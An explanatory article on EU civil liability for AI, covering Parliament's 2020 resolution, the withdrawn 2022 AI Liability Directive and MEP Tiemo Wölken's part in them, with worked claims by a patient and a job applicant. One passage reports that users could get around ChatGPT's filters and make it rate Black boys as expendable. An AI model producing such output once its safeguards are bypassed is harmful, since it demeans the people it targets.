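# Tiemo Wölken on civil liability for artificial intelligence

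## What is AI liability, and what was Wölken's part in the EU debate?

Civil liability for artificial intelligence is the law on who must compensate a person when an AI system causes harm. The injured person brings the claim and receives the compensation. Under regulation such as the EU's AI Act of 2024, public authorities supervise companies and can fine them, but the fines do not compensate the injured person. The European Parliament asked for special liability rules for AI in 2020. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a different law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, and withdrew it in 2025.

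Tiemo Wölken is a German Social Democrat, a lawyer by training and a member of the European Parliament since 2016. He has sat on its Legal Affairs Committee, which led on both files, first as a full member and later as a substitute. In July 2025 he announced a court action against the Commission over its secrecy about the withdrawal. Evelyne Gebhardt, not Wölken, was their group's negotiator on the 2020 request, and Brando Benifei was its negotiator on the directive in its last year.

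### What an injured person has to prove

European national laws usually start from fault-based liability, under which a defendant pays only for failing to take the care that the law required. The claimant must prove damage, fault and a causal link between the two. The duty to prove a disputed fact is called the burden of proof, and whoever bears it loses if the fact stays unproved. Trials often end with some fact still in doubt, so the rule on who must prove it can decide the case by itself.

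A hospital might run its scans through diagnostic software. The software marks a patient's scan as clear, the radiologist agrees, and eight months later another doctor finds a tumour that has become much harder to treat. The patient sues the hospital.

Her medical records easily show the damage, but to prove fault she has to find something the hospital did wrong. Perhaps it skipped an update, or used the software with a type of scanner on which the maker had never tested it. She did not see the hospital buy and configure the system, and without its logs and contracts she hardly knows which lapse to allege. There may also have been no lapse. Diagnostic tools miss some tumours even when used carefully, and if that happened here, she has no fault-based claim against the hospital.

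Even if she finds a skipped update, she still has to show that the updated version would have caught this tumour and that earlier treatment would have spared her some of the harm. Courts are familiar with the second question from medical cases. The first is harder because a machine-learning model produces its answer from a very large number of numerical settings fitted to past data, and an expert usually can't tell from those settings why it gave a particular answer. The obvious test is to run the old scan through both versions, but that requires access to both, and they belong to the supplier.

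It can also be unclear whom to sue. One company may have trained the model, another may have supplied the images, a third may have built the software into the scanner, and the hospital may have chosen how suspicious a shadow must look before the software flags it. Each can blame the others. The error may even result from a combination of choices, none of which was careless on its own.

People on different sides of the debate accepted that this was a problem. Kullas and Harta (2024), in *AI Liability*, a brief for the German think tank cep, write that people who claim AI has harmed them have considerable difficulty providing evidence. Parliament's summary of the Commission's case for the directive, *Adapting non-contractual civil liability rules to artificial intelligence (AI Liability Directive)*, describes national rules based on fault as unsuited to such claims. It also cites a 2020 survey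 in which European companies ranked liability among their top three barriers to using AI, so the uncertainty was a problem for potential defendants too. Gebhardt went further in the S&D Group's 2020 press release *Artificial Intelligence needs to protect consumers and human creators*, calling it impossible for ordinary users to identify the causal link. That was overstated, because a patient with a good expert and a court order for the hospital's records could sometimes identify the link, though the cost would put many people off trying.

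Lawmakers can make the claimant's task easier in several ways, which politicians sometimes confuse. One is strict liability, which removes the question of fault by making a defendant liable for harm that an activity or thing causes, however careful the defendant was. The patient no longer needs to know about the update, and the hospital cannot escape liability by proving that it installed every one. She must still show that the false all-clear delayed her treatment and that the delay harmed her, but she doesn't have to show what went wrong inside the software or why.

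A shift in the burden of proof is milder than strict liability. If it applies to fault, the hospital is still liable only for carelessness, but it has to prove that it was careful. A hospital with complete maintenance records wins under a shifted burden but loses under strict liability. If it has lost the records, it loses under both, whereas in an ordinary fault-based claim the patient would probably lose because the records were missing.

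Lawmakers can also use a rebuttable presumption, a fact that the court takes as true until the other side disproves it. A presumption can cover fault, causation or only one step of the causal chain. In the version set out below, the patient must prove that the hospital skipped the update. The court then assumes that the skipped update caused the false all-clear unless the hospital shows otherwise.

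| Rule | Was the hospital careless? | Did the carelessness produce the false all-clear? | Did the false all-clear harm the patient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fault-based liability | Patient proves it | Patient proves it | Patient proves it |
| Fault-based liability with a presumption of causation | Patient proves it | Hospital must disprove it | Patient proves it |
| Fault-based liability with the burden of proof on fault shifted | Hospital must disprove it | Hospital must disprove it | Patient proves it |
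| Strict liability | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Patient proves it |

The last column is the same in every row because each rule, in the form given here, requires the patient to connect the software's answer to her injury. The presumption of causation helps her only after she has proved carelessness, and many claims of this kind would fail at that step.

### Who can make an EU law, and who negotiates it

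With few exceptions, only the European Commission can propose EU legislation. Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets Parliament, by a majority of all its members, ask the Commission for a proposal. The Commission may refuse, but it must give reasons. Parliament used this article for its 2020 resolution, as the Commission's *Liability Rules for Artificial Intelligence* confirms. Members attached a full draft regulation to their request, but the draft had no legal force.

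Once the Commission makes a proposal, Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, have an equal say and must agree on a text. Until they do, the Commission can generally withdraw the proposal.

A parliamentary committee appoints a rapporteur, who drafts Parliament's text and leads the negotiations over it. Each of the other political groups may name a shadow rapporteur, who negotiates on the group's behalf, proposes changes and advises colleagues how to vote. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat from the centre-right European People's Party, was the rapporteur for the 2020 resolution. Parltrack, a website that compiles Parliament's procedural records, lists six shadow rapporteurs, one for each of the other groups.

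Groups also appoint a coordinator in each committee. Coordinators negotiate which group gets which report, assign files within their own group and try to keep its members voting together. The post is influential, mostly out of public view. A shadow rapporteur's work on a file is recorded in amendments and speeches, but a coordinator may have shaped the same file by choosing the shadow rapporteur or trading the file for another, and the published record would not show it.

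This makes it hard to credit an adopted text to one person. Seven groups bargained over the 2020 resolution, and members who disliked parts of it may have voted for the whole. A group's press release is better evidence of what that group wanted, but it too can hide disagreement within the group. The only firm evidence of Wölken's own opinion is what he said or signed himself.

Parliament adopted its request on 20 October 2020, and the Commission published the proposed directive on 28 September 2022. According to the European Parliament's running account of the file, *AI liability directive*, discussions then stopped until the AI Act was adopted and resumed after the Commission sent an updated version in July 2024. Sasdelli, in *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, dates the announcement of the withdrawal to 11 February 2025. The formal withdrawal followed in October.

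### Wölken's offices and files

In 2020 Wölken was coordinator in the Legal Affairs Committee for the Socialists and Democrats (S&D), the centre-left group. As rapporteur, he also drafted one of the reports in which Parliament set out what it wanted from the future Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. His report covered the commercial and civil law aspects. Parliament adopted it on the same day as the liability resolution, and both requested legislation under the same treaty article.

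Wölken's file on artificial intelligence that year was intellectual property. The press release in which Gebhardt described the problem of causation covers both that subject and civil liability. In it, the S&D Group introduces Gebhardt as its shadow rapporteur on civil liability, and only she discusses that topic. Wölken appears as coordinator and as shadow rapporteur on intellectual property rights for the development of AI. He talks about protecting human creators and about data, which he wants "shared and accessible, not owned", so that a few large technology companies do not control the field. He does not mention compensation, fault or proof. As coordinator he probably had a say in giving the liability file to Gebhardt, but this is an inference from how the role works.

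Wölken took part in the S&D Group's discussion of the subject. The programme for its *S&D Juri Workshop Civil Liability Regime for Artificial Intelligence* (JURI is the Legal Affairs Committee) lists him as chair and closing speaker. The other speakers included the head of the Commission's contract law unit, a European trade union leader, a policy adviser from the German consumer federation, an academic from the Commission's expert group on liability, and a manager from the advertising technology company Criteo, who spoke for the European Tech Alliance. Wölken plainly followed the question and knew the people working on it, but the programme does not show which of them he agreed with.

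Wölken's largest body of written work on AI concerns the AI Act. Parltrack's *165 Amendments of Tiemo WÖLKEN related to 2021/0106(COD)* collects the changes to the Commission's draft that carry his name. He is best described as their "author or co-author", since members often sign amendments jointly. The amendments to the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose, mostly date from 24 March 2022 and went to the Legal Affairs Committee.

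Some of these amendments relate to problems that arise in liability claims. The Commission acknowledged in its draft that AI can cause material or immaterial harm. Wölken added that this harm may affect one person, several people, groups or society as a whole. The Commission wanted "a certain degree" of transparency from high-risk systems, which face stricter rules under the Act. Wölken asked for a "sufficient" degree, and he wanted users to be able to interpret the output easily. He also asked for similar information about general-purpose systems that might have high-risk uses, so that the organisations deploying them could run their own tests.

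Another amendment concerns AI that manipulates people. The Commission's recital called for a ban on certain systems "intended" to distort human behaviour. Wölken replaced that word with "used" and cut the phrase about intention from a later sentence. An authority applying his wording would have had less need to show what the maker intended. Strict liability also makes the defendant's state of mind matter less, but the resemblance is limited because the recital is about which products to ban and gives nobody a claim for compensation.

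The same caution applies to the transparency amendments. Better documentation would help whoever later had to reconstruct an error, which in the example above is the patient. But the amendments direct the information to users and deployers, in this case the hospital, and she would still need a court or some other rule to get it from the hospital. The amendments do support the more modest conclusion that Wölken regarded the opacity of AI systems as a problem for the law to solve and wanted wider duties on companies than the Commission had proposed.

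It is only partly clear who represented the Socialists and Democrats on the 2022 directive. Madiega (2023), *Artificial intelligence liability directive*, a briefing from Parliament's research service, lists Voss as rapporteur once again but leaves the line for shadow rapporteurs empty. The group's negotiator before the European election of June 2024 therefore remains unidentified, and there is no good reason to assume it was Wölken. He had also given up the post of coordinator by then. ESNS's *Ibán García Del Blanco*, a profile from some time after March 2022, describes the Spanish member García del Blanco as the group's coordinator in the committee.

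After the election, the Italian member Brando Benifei was appointed shadow rapporteur in the Legal Affairs Committee on 18 November 2024, according to *Brando BENIFEI*, MP of the Week's page of statistics on his work. Sasdelli also names him as the group's shadow there in 2025. Benifei and the rapporteur, Axel Voss, later wrote to the Commission asking it to bring the directive back, as the headline of Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI liability directive* reports. According to the S&D Group's *New liability rules for defective products fit for digital age*, Maria-Manuel Leitão-Marques and René Repasi were the group's shadows on the revised Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products.

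By then Wölken's main responsibilities were in other areas. The S&D Group made him its coordinator on the Environment Committee in July 2024, according to Table.Media's *S&D and Greens appoint further coordinators* (2024). The group's undated profile, *Tiemo WÖLKEN*, lists that post and his membership of the Public Health Committee and the delegation for relations with South Africa. He remained a substitute on the Legal Affairs Committee, which lets him speak there and vote when a full member of his group is absent. He held no negotiating post on the directive when he announced on 22 July 2025 that he would take the Commission to court. Agence Europe's *Tiemo Wölken takes European Commission to court over withdrawal of ‘AILD’ Directive* reports that he objected to the Commission's lack of transparency, after sending it several requests for access to official documents.

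## What did Wölken's group seek in Parliament's 2020 liability report?

Evelyne Gebhardt, who negotiated the report for the Socialists and Democrats, set out the group's demands in a press release for the October 2020 plenary debate. She wanted operators of high-risk AI systems to be strictly liable. For harm from "low-risk" AI, she wanted a "full reversal of the burden of proof" in favour of the injured person. She also wanted compensation to cover non-material harm, such as violations of personality rights or discrimination over sex, health, ethnicity or creed. She argued that liability should depend on control over the risk, with "primary responsibility at the door of producers and developers".

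Gebhardt said her group had worked to put strict liability and the reversal into Parliament's position, and had "fought hard" over non-material harm. Readers can check how much of this the group achieved by looking at the draft that began the negotiations and her amendments to it.

### Wölken's words and vote

Wölken's part of the press release was about intellectual property, and none of these demands comes from him. On 19 October Parliament debated the liability text together with five other reports, and he presented his own, on the planned Digital Services Act. According to the European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2020), he criticised platforms for deleting lawful posts, opposed upload filters and asked for users to have more control over personalised advertising. He argued that an online platform must not be a "black box" and that people must be able to follow its decisions.

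At the end of the speech, he said that Europe did not yet lead in developing artificial intelligence, but that AI there had to follow European principles, values and fundamental rights. He said nothing about compensation for harm from AI. His black-box remark comes closest to the problem of proof, but it was about how platforms moderate posts.

Parltrack's July 2024 listing shows no amendments by Wölken on the liability file. Parliament adopted the resolution on 20 October by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's summary of *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020). The summary gives only the totals, but Wölken very probably voted in favour, because his group had announced that it would.

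### The scheme that Parliament adopted

The annex to the European Parliament's resolution *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) is a draft regulation on claims against operators. A frontend operator has some control over the risk of running an AI system and benefits from running it. A backend operator continuously defines the technology's features and provides data and essential support. In the missed tumour example, the hospital would be the frontend operator. The software supplier could be a backend operator if it kept adjusting the model and feeding it data, unless the Product Liability Directive already covered its liability.

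If both are operators, the patient can claim the whole sum from either. The one that pays can then recover a share from the other, in proportion to their control over the risk, but only once she has received all the compensation she is owed. An agreement with an operator that limits her rights under the regulation has no effect.

What she must prove depends on whether the system is high-risk. Parliament defined high risk as a significant potential for an autonomous system to cause harm in a way that is random and goes beyond what people can reasonably expect. Only systems on an exhaustive list would count, and the Commission would review the list at least every six months. The rapporteur's draft of 4 May, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (Voss, 2020), had proposed five entries: drones, highly automated vehicles, autonomous traffic management systems, autonomous robots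 and autonomous cleaning machines for public places. The adopted text has a placeholder instead of the list.

The hospital's software would have been an unlikely candidate. The recitals contrast people in a public square, whom nobody can identify in advance, with people who have usually consented to the use of an AI system, such as surgical patients.

The operator of a listed system is strictly liable, so it cannot avoid liability by proving due diligence or arguing that the system acted autonomously. It is not liable for harm caused by force majeure, an extraordinary event beyond its control, and it pays less if the victim contributed to the harm. It must also carry liability insurance, much as a car owner does.

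The draft caps compensation at EUR 2 million for death or injury and EUR 1 million for property damage or significant non-material harm that leads to economic loss. Claims for death or injury expire 30 years after the harm. Claims for property damage and economic loss expire 10 years after the loss or 30 years after the operation that caused it, whichever comes first.

For every other system, liability depends on fault, but the operator has to disprove it. The operator must prove either that the system was running without the operator's knowledge despite all reasonable precautions, or that the operator chose a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and regularly installed all available updates. If a hacker caused the harm and cannot be found or pay, the operator must pay instead.

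National law sets the amounts and time limits for these claims, so the EU caps do not apply. A patient with a claim against a careless hospital might therefore receive more than a pedestrian who suffers the same injuries from a listed robot.

Members also wanted strict liability for unlisted systems that had repeatedly caused serious harm. They put this request in the body of the resolution but not in the draft regulation.

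### Two victims and one cap

Suppose a listed delivery robot runs into two people on a pavement. One loses EUR 1.8 million, mostly in care costs and lost earnings, and the other loses EUR 1.2 million. Their claims total EUR 3 million, which is EUR 1 million over the cap for injury.

Article 5(2) deals with this by reducing every victim's compensation in the same proportion. The available EUR 2 million is two-thirds of the total, so the first victim receives EUR 1.2 million and the second EUR 800,000. If the robot had hit only the first victim, he would have received the full EUR 1.8 million, which is EUR 600,000 more.

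This calculation assumes that the cap applies to the whole accident, but the wording is unclear. In Voss's draft, the cap for death or injury was EUR 10 million, expressly as a total for "one or several persons". The adopted text lowers the cap to EUR 2 million and applies it to harm to "an affected person". According to a recital, the ceiling is low because the regulation deals with harm to a single person. This suggests that each victim has a separate cap, in which case both people in the example would recover everything.

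But the negotiators kept Voss's rule on proportional reductions word for word. The rule would have almost no effect if every victim had a separate cap, and courts usually avoid readings that make a provision pointless. A cap per accident is therefore the safer reading, though the rule may be left over from the earlier draft. If the cap does apply per accident, Parliament cut the maximum for an accident with several injured people by four-fifths.

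The two victims could try to recover the missing EUR 1 million from the manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive, but they would have to prove that the robot was defective. Parliament also encouraged national governments to set up temporary funds for exceptional cases in which losses far exceeded the caps.

### What the group won and lost

Gebhardt had asked for a very different scheme in May. Parltrack's *Activities of Evelyne GEBHARDT related to 2020/2014(INL)* lists 121 amendments under her name, split between the Legal Affairs Committee and the consumer protection committee. They would have abolished the high-risk class, on the grounds that a system's earlier classification is irrelevant once someone has suffered harm and that supposedly low-risk systems can also cause severe harm.

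Instead, she proposed a claim in two steps. The injured person would first claim against the frontend operator, which could avoid liability by proving that it had regularly installed all updates. If the frontend operator was not at fault, the backend operator would be strictly liable. For example, if a hospital had a complete update log, the company that continuously shaped and supported its software would pay instead of the hospital, even if the company had been careful.

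| Issue | Voss's draft, May 2020 | Gebhardt's amendments, May 2020 | Adopted text, October 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | Deployers, roughly the later frontend operators | Frontend and backend operators | Frontend operators, and backend operators outside the Product Liability Directive |
| High-risk systems | Strict liability | No separate class | Strict liability |
| Other systems | Presumed fault | For all systems, presumed fault of the frontend operator, then strict liability of the backend operator | Presumed fault |
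| Cap for death or injury | EUR 10 million per accident | None | EUR 2 million |
| Cap for property damage | EUR 2 million per accident | None | EUR 1 million |
| Non-material harm | Excluded | Included | Included if significant and with verifiable economic loss |
| Insurance | Compulsory for high-risk systems | No general duty, but a fund for uninsured harm | Compulsory for high-risk systems |

Voss's draft thus already contained strict liability for high-risk AI and presumed fault for other AI more than three weeks before Gebhardt tabled her amendments. Her group did not introduce either rule, though it may have defended both against members who wanted weaker ones, and its support may have helped them survive. Her own amendments would have removed strict liability for high-risk systems as a separate rule.

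The adopted text did move towards her on backend operators and on access to information. Voss would have obliged the producer to cooperate only with the deployer, whereas Parliament extended the duty to the injured person. The record supports saying that the group got these changes, but other groups may have asked for them too. The group clearly lost on caps. She had wanted full compensation, but the final ceilings were lower than the ones she had tried to delete.

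The gain on non-material harm was smaller than the press release implied. Suppose recruitment software rejects an applicant because of her ethnicity. She may have a claim under the scheme if she can prove a significant loss of income. If she finds an equally well-paid job the following week, the scheme gives her nothing for the discrimination itself. She might still have a claim under anti-discrimination law, which the draft regulation leaves in place.

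Voss had excluded non-material harm altogether because he thought specialised laws dealt with it better. Even the compromise was tentative, as Parliament asked the Commission to study whether including this kind of harm was legally sound and necessary. In the plenary debate, Voss presented the matter as a question for the Commission to examine.

### How far the burden of proof moved

Gebhardt's phrase "full reversal" also goes further than the adopted text. Article 8 requires the operator to disprove fault, but it contains no presumption that the AI system caused the harm. A recital also states that merely operating an autonomous system is not sufficient grounds for a claim.

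Because the patient need not explain the error, the rule meets Gebhardt's wish that consumers should not have to prove how a flaw in the technology caused their damage. Voss likewise said in the debate that victims should not have to show whether the software, the hardware, the algorithm or the way someone ran the system was to blame. But the patient must still show that the false all-clear caused her injury. If the tumour was already untreatable on the day of the scan, she loses, even if the hospital kept no records.

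One of Gebhardt's amendments in May would have made it "sufficient for the consumer to demonstrate that there has been damage" under a revised Product Liability Directive. Taken literally, that would have let anyone with an injury make a manufacturer prove that its product was not the cause. Parliament instead asked the Commission only to consider reversing the burden of proof in clearly defined cases, after a proper assessment.

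A well-organised hospital could use a certificate and its logs to rebut the presumption of fault. Under the recitals, a court should presume that an operator chose its system carefully if the system had a suitable certificate, and that it maintained the system carefully if it installed every available update. The court should also presume that the operator ran the system carefully if it proves that it monitored the system regularly and reported irregularities to the manufacturer.

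The producer's duty to provide information might help her prove causation by giving her the technical records she lacks. However, the duty extends only as far as the significance of the claim warrants, and the draft sets no penalty for a producer that refuses. Another amendment under Gebhardt's name would have made it compulsory to deposit documentation, including the source code and the data the system used. That would have helped a claimant with a good expert more, but Parliament did not adopt it.

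### Should the operator or the manufacturer pay?

Gebhardt's remaining demand, that producers and developers should bear the primary responsibility, is hard to reconcile with a regulation about operators. In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Wagner (2021), a law professor at Humboldt University in Berlin, called this focus on user liability misguided because manufacturers determine the safety features of AI systems. The owner of a self-driving car can install updates and decide when to use it, but cannot improve the way it recognises cyclists. Holding the owner liable gives the manufacturer only an indirect reason to do so.

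Wagner did not endorse the group's remedy, though, because he thought the new category of backend operator created needless friction with the Product Liability Directive. The adopted text supports his criticism. A backend operator that is also a producer falls under the directive, but if a single company both produces and operates the system, the new regulation takes precedence. Parliament also asked for the directive's definition of a producer to include backend operators. Since the regulation excludes backend operators whose liability the directive already covers, that change would have removed much of the category Gebhardt had pressed for.

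The best reply to the objection about manufacturers comes from the explanatory statement to Voss's draft, written more than a year before Wagner's paper. Voss argued that manufacturers already faced claims under the Product Liability Directive, and that the gap was in claims against the people who put AI systems to use. They decide on the use, have most of the control over the risk and benefit from it. A passer-by has no contract with them and could rarely prove that they were at fault.

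The scheme also lets an operator that has paid a victim in full seek the money from the producer of a defective system. The victim has an identifiable defendant, who must be insured if the system is high-risk. The operator must prove the defect to recover the money, but a hospital or a fleet company can do that more easily than a patient or a pedestrian.

This answer works well for professional operators but poorly for households. According to the recitals, some operators are "mere consumers". The owner of a listed household robot would have to insure it, compensate any visitor it injured and then pursue the manufacturer. If the robot injured the owner, the regulation would provide no claim, because its definition of an affected person excludes the operator. That is hard to reconcile with Gebhardt's stated aim of protecting consumers.

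Wagner also warned that fault-based liability for ordinary AI would force some member states to give up more generous rules. France, for example, can hold the keeper of an object liable for the harm it causes without proof of fault. A recital in the adopted text makes an exception for stricter national laws, which suggests that Parliament did not intend this result. But a recital cannot override an article, and Article 8 contains no such exception, though the Commission could have fixed this by moving the exception there from the recital.

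## How far did the 2022 directive meet those demands?

The AI Liability Directive only partly met these demands. It contained no strict liability, and the injured person still had to prove fault. Instead, it made claims easier to prove in two ways. Courts could order companies to hand over evidence about high-risk AI systems, and could presume that a defendant's carelessness had influenced what the AI system did.

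The Commission's proposal covers fault-based claims that do not arise from a contract. The claimant can be a private person, a company, an insurer that has paid the victim, or someone acting for several victims. National law still determines what counts as fault and which kinds of harm courts can compensate. Countries may keep rules that help claimants more, including strict liability. The proposal uses the AI Act's definition of "high-risk", which covers software for screening job applications.

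### A rejected applicant's claim

Suppose a logistics company buys software that scores CVs for a manager's job and automatically rejects everyone below a threshold. An applicant with a Turkish surname receives a rejection eleven minutes after she applies, while a former colleague with a German surname and a nearly identical CV gets an interview.

Her claim falls within the directive because nobody at the company read her application. Under recital 15, the directive does not cover harm from a human decision for which the AI system only supplied information or advice. The Commission reasoned that a claimant can trace such harm to a person's act, so causation is no harder to prove than usual. This reasoning is doubtful if a recruiter spends four seconds on each application and always follows the score. The claim of the patient with the missed tumour might also have fallen outside the directive,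 since a radiologist had agreed with the software.

The applicant first asks the company and the software's maker for their records. If they refuse, she can ask a court to order disclosure before she sues anyone, but she must present enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible. The two CVs and the eleven minutes might be enough. The court may order only what is necessary and proportionate, and it must consider trade secrets. She would be more likely to get the log of her own application and the results of any bias tests than the source code.

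If a defendant disobeys the order, the court presumes the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove, though the defendant can rebut this. The 2020 draft had no such penalty, but the 2022 penalty has gaps. It does not apply when a company ignores the claimant's first letter, or when a software maker she has not sued refuses to provide evidence. On the wording of Article 3(5), a company could even disobey an order made before the lawsuit without triggering the presumption.

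If the companies do comply, she has to prove fault herself. If she sues the maker of a high-risk system, she must show that it breached the AI Act's requirements on training data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security, or corrective action. The records might show that the maker trained the software on one client's past hiring decisions, with hardly any foreign surnames among the successful candidates, and never checked it for bias. That would probably breach the rules on data. If she sues the employer, she could show that it ignored the instructions for use, failed to monitor the system or fed it irrelevant data. The breached duty must also directly protect against the harm she suffered, so a failure to file paperwork with an authority would not help her.

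She would then normally have to show that the skewed training data lowered her score. Under Article 4, however, the court presumes that the breach influenced the score if the circumstances make this reasonably likely. The maker could rebut the presumption by rerunning her application under a German surname and getting the same result.

For high-risk systems, the court must not apply the presumption if the defendant shows that the claimant can reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove the link herself. A company might therefore deprive her of the presumption by disclosing everything. The Commission wanted to reward good documentation, but logs are of little use without a statistician to analyse them, and few rejected applicants can pay for one. Much would have depended on what evidence and expertise courts regarded as reasonably accessible.

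The directive gives no right to disclosure for systems that are not high-risk. For those systems, the presumption of a causal link applies only if the court finds the link excessively difficult to prove.

Finally, she must prove that the rejection harmed her. If 200 people applied for one job, she will struggle to show that she would have got it and earned the salary. Whether she can claim for the discrimination itself depends on national law. To win, she has to prove a breach of duty (unless the court presumes it), circumstances that make it likely the breach influenced her score, and damage resulting from the rejection.

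She might not have needed the directive's presumption against the employer. EU law on racial discrimination already requires an employer to disprove discrimination once an applicant has established facts that suggest it. The directive would have been more useful for getting the records and pursuing the software maker.

### Why the Commission postponed strict liability

| Issue | Parliament's 2020 draft | Commission's 2022 proposal |
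|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | For listed high-risk systems | None, but a later review |
| Fault, where it matters | Operator must disprove it | Claimant must prove it, unless the defendant disobeys a disclosure order |
| Link between fault and output | Claimant need not prove it | Court presumes it under certain conditions |
| Link between output and harm | Claimant must prove it | Claimant must prove it |
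| Non-material harm | Only if significant and with verifiable economic loss | Whatever national law covers |
| Compulsory insurance | For listed high-risk systems | None, but a later review |

The 2020 draft would have helped the job applicant on fault. Recruitment software was unlikely to be on Parliament's high-risk list, but the employer would still have had to prove that it chose and monitored the software carefully. The Commission's proposal could have served her better on harm, because some national laws compensate victims of discrimination even if they lose no income. The proposal came closer to Evelyne Gebhardt's demand on non-material harm than the text Parliament adopted, but only in countries whose law already allowed such claims.

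In its impact assessment, the Commission compared three options: easing the burden of proof, adding strict liability and compulsory insurance for certain uses, or easing the burden now and reconsidering strict liability later. It chose the third, which ranked highest overall on effectiveness, efficiency, coherence and proportionality.

In its explanatory memorandum, the Commission gave two reasons for not introducing strict liability immediately. National legal traditions differed, and the AI products that might endanger the general public were not yet widely on sale. The Commission also feared that fully reversing the burden of proof would expose companies to higher liability risks, hamper innovation and slow the adoption of AI. Businesses had objected to such a reversal in the consultation.

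Consumer organisations had asked for much more. In the consultation, they, individual citizens and academic institutions strongly supported harmonised strict liability with compulsory insurance. Most businesses that replied considered strict liability disproportionate, although smaller ones were more open to easing the burden of proof. The 233 responses came from people and organisations that chose to take part, so they are better evidence of what interest groups wanted than of public opinion.

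The Commission's point about the market had some merit in 2022. Without a record of accidents, insurers would have had little basis for setting premiums, and Parliament itself had left its list of high-risk systems blank. But strict liability is a small burden when hardly anyone sells the products it covers, and with early rules, manufacturers and insurers would have known what to prepare for.

Countries would have had two years to write the directive into national law, and the review would have followed five years after that. Under the timetable that Voss later set for Parliament, the plenary would have voted in February 2026, so the review could not have come before 2033. It would not have obliged the Commission to propose anything.

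### Wölken's statements and his group's position

Wölken made no known public statement about strict liability or the burden of proof in the directive between September 2022 and January 2025.

In early February 2023 Wölken announced on Twitter that he had given a speech in Parliament written by ChatGPT and that nobody had noticed. According to Basic Thinking's *SPD-Politiker hält Rede von ChatGPT und keiner merkt's* (2023), he warned that such systems depend on training data that often contains errors. He also said that users could easily get around ChatGPT's filters and make it rate Black boys as expendable, which he called unacceptable. Defects like these might have caused the applicant's rejection, but he did not discuss who should compensate her.

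Wölken's amendments to the AI Act address the rejected applicant's situation more closely, although they date from six months before the Commission proposed the directive. Parltrack's collection includes one on AI in recruitment and the workplace. The Commission's recital already warned that such systems could perpetuate discrimination. The amendment added that trade unions and workers' representatives should have access to any documentation created under the Act for systems used at their workplace. A union could have used those documents to spot a biased screening tool, but the amendment would not have given the applicant the same right, because she did not work there.

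The Socialists and Democrats and the radical left spoke in favour of the directive when the Internal Market Committee debated it on 28 January 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*. They cited wider rights for consumers in disputes and the need to regulate a fast-growing technology. In February 2025, the Socialists and Democrats' negotiator, Brando Benifei, said harmonised rules would have offered "consumers clarity when AI systems cause harm", according to Primehitz's *Lawmakers reject Commission decision to scrap AI liability rules* (2025).

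The group was supporting a much weaker law than the one Gebhardt had sought in 2020. It may have given up on strict liability, or it may have regarded the directive as a base to amend. Benifei's appeal to clarity fits either explanation, and neither shows which course Wölken preferred.

### What product liability covers

Much of the argument over the directive concerned the revised Product Liability Directive, which the Commission had proposed on the same day. Parliament approved it in March 2024 by 543 votes to 6, with 58 abstentions, according to Parltrack's *2022/0302(COD) Liability for defective products*. It entered into force in December 2024 and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still governs earlier products.

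The revised law keeps strict liability for manufacturers and counts software as a product. The S&D Group says it led the opposition to right-wing parties that did not want the rules to apply to all software. It argued that victims of a faulty smart fire alarm should not be better off than victims of a faulty computer program. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim may be able to sue the importer instead. Latham & Watkins' *New EU Product Liability Directive Comes Into Force* (2024) also lists authorised representatives, companies that store and dispatch goods, and in certain cases online platforms as possible defendants.

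In product liability cases, claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but courts can order disclosure and presume some of these facts. The Commission deliberately gave the two directives similar tools, but their scope differs considerably. According to VLAIO's *Questions & Answers*, a copy of the Commission's explainer on a Flemish government website, product liability covers only claims by private individuals for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. The AI Liability Directive also covered claims by companies, claims against careless users, and claims for any harm that national law recognises, including discrimination and breaches of privacy.

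The patient with the missed tumour could use the revised law against the software's manufacturer if the software was defective. She could not use it against a hospital that had carelessly skipped an update, the kind of defendant Parliament had in mind in 2020. The job applicant could not use it at all, because product liability covers neither discrimination nor purely economic losses such as losing the chance of a job.

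The same gap affects chatbots. Euronews (2025) reported that a parliamentary study presented in January 2025 pointed to problems with large language models because they fell outside product liability. The revised law covers software, so the problem is probably the type of harm more than the technology. If a chatbot falsely tells an employer that someone has a criminal record, it may ruin that person's reputation without injuring anyone or damaging property.

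### Was the AI Liability Directive still needed?

The study that Euronews described was a complementary impact assessment, requested by the Legal Affairs Committee and published by Parliament's research service on 19 September 2024. It recommended extending the directive to general-purpose AI, other "high-impact" systems and software, according to the European Parliament. It also proposed turning the directive into a regulation on software liability. A regulation applies directly in every member state, whereas countries may differ in how they write a directive into their own law.

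Accounts of the study differ on strict liability. The headline of Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability* presents it as a recommendation. But according to Covington & Burling, a law firm, the researchers recommended assessing in more detail whether to include strict liability in a future version, and set out arguments on both sides. Linklaters' *Tackling AI liability* reports their complaint that the Commission had not properly analysed strict liability with caps or a full but rebuttable reversal of the burden of proof, which were close to the two main parts of Parliament's 2020 scheme. The study therefore supported reconsidering strict liability, which is less than the headline suggests.

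A later study for Parliament, published in July 2025, went further. According to Inside Privacy's *Strict Liability*, it concluded that neither directive dealt adequately with high-risk AI and that the EU needed a dedicated strict liability regime.

Opponents in Parliament thought even the Commission's modest proposal went too far. In the January 2025 debate Kosma Złotowski, a Polish conservative who was drafting the Internal Market Committee's opinion, wanted to reject it and wait to see how the revised product liability law worked. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, called it "profoundly unnecessary" and said nobody had found a case that existing law did not cover. In May 2025 the Internal Market Committee called the directive premature and unnecessary, and urged the Legal Affairs Committee to propose rejecting it.

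Waiting made sense for physical injuries, where the two laws overlapped and nobody had yet seen the new one in use. It made less sense for discrimination, which product liability would not cover however long Parliament waited. Hahn's argument was stronger, because national law does give the job applicant a claim. But a right to sue does not answer the Commission's argument that people like her could not get the evidence to win.

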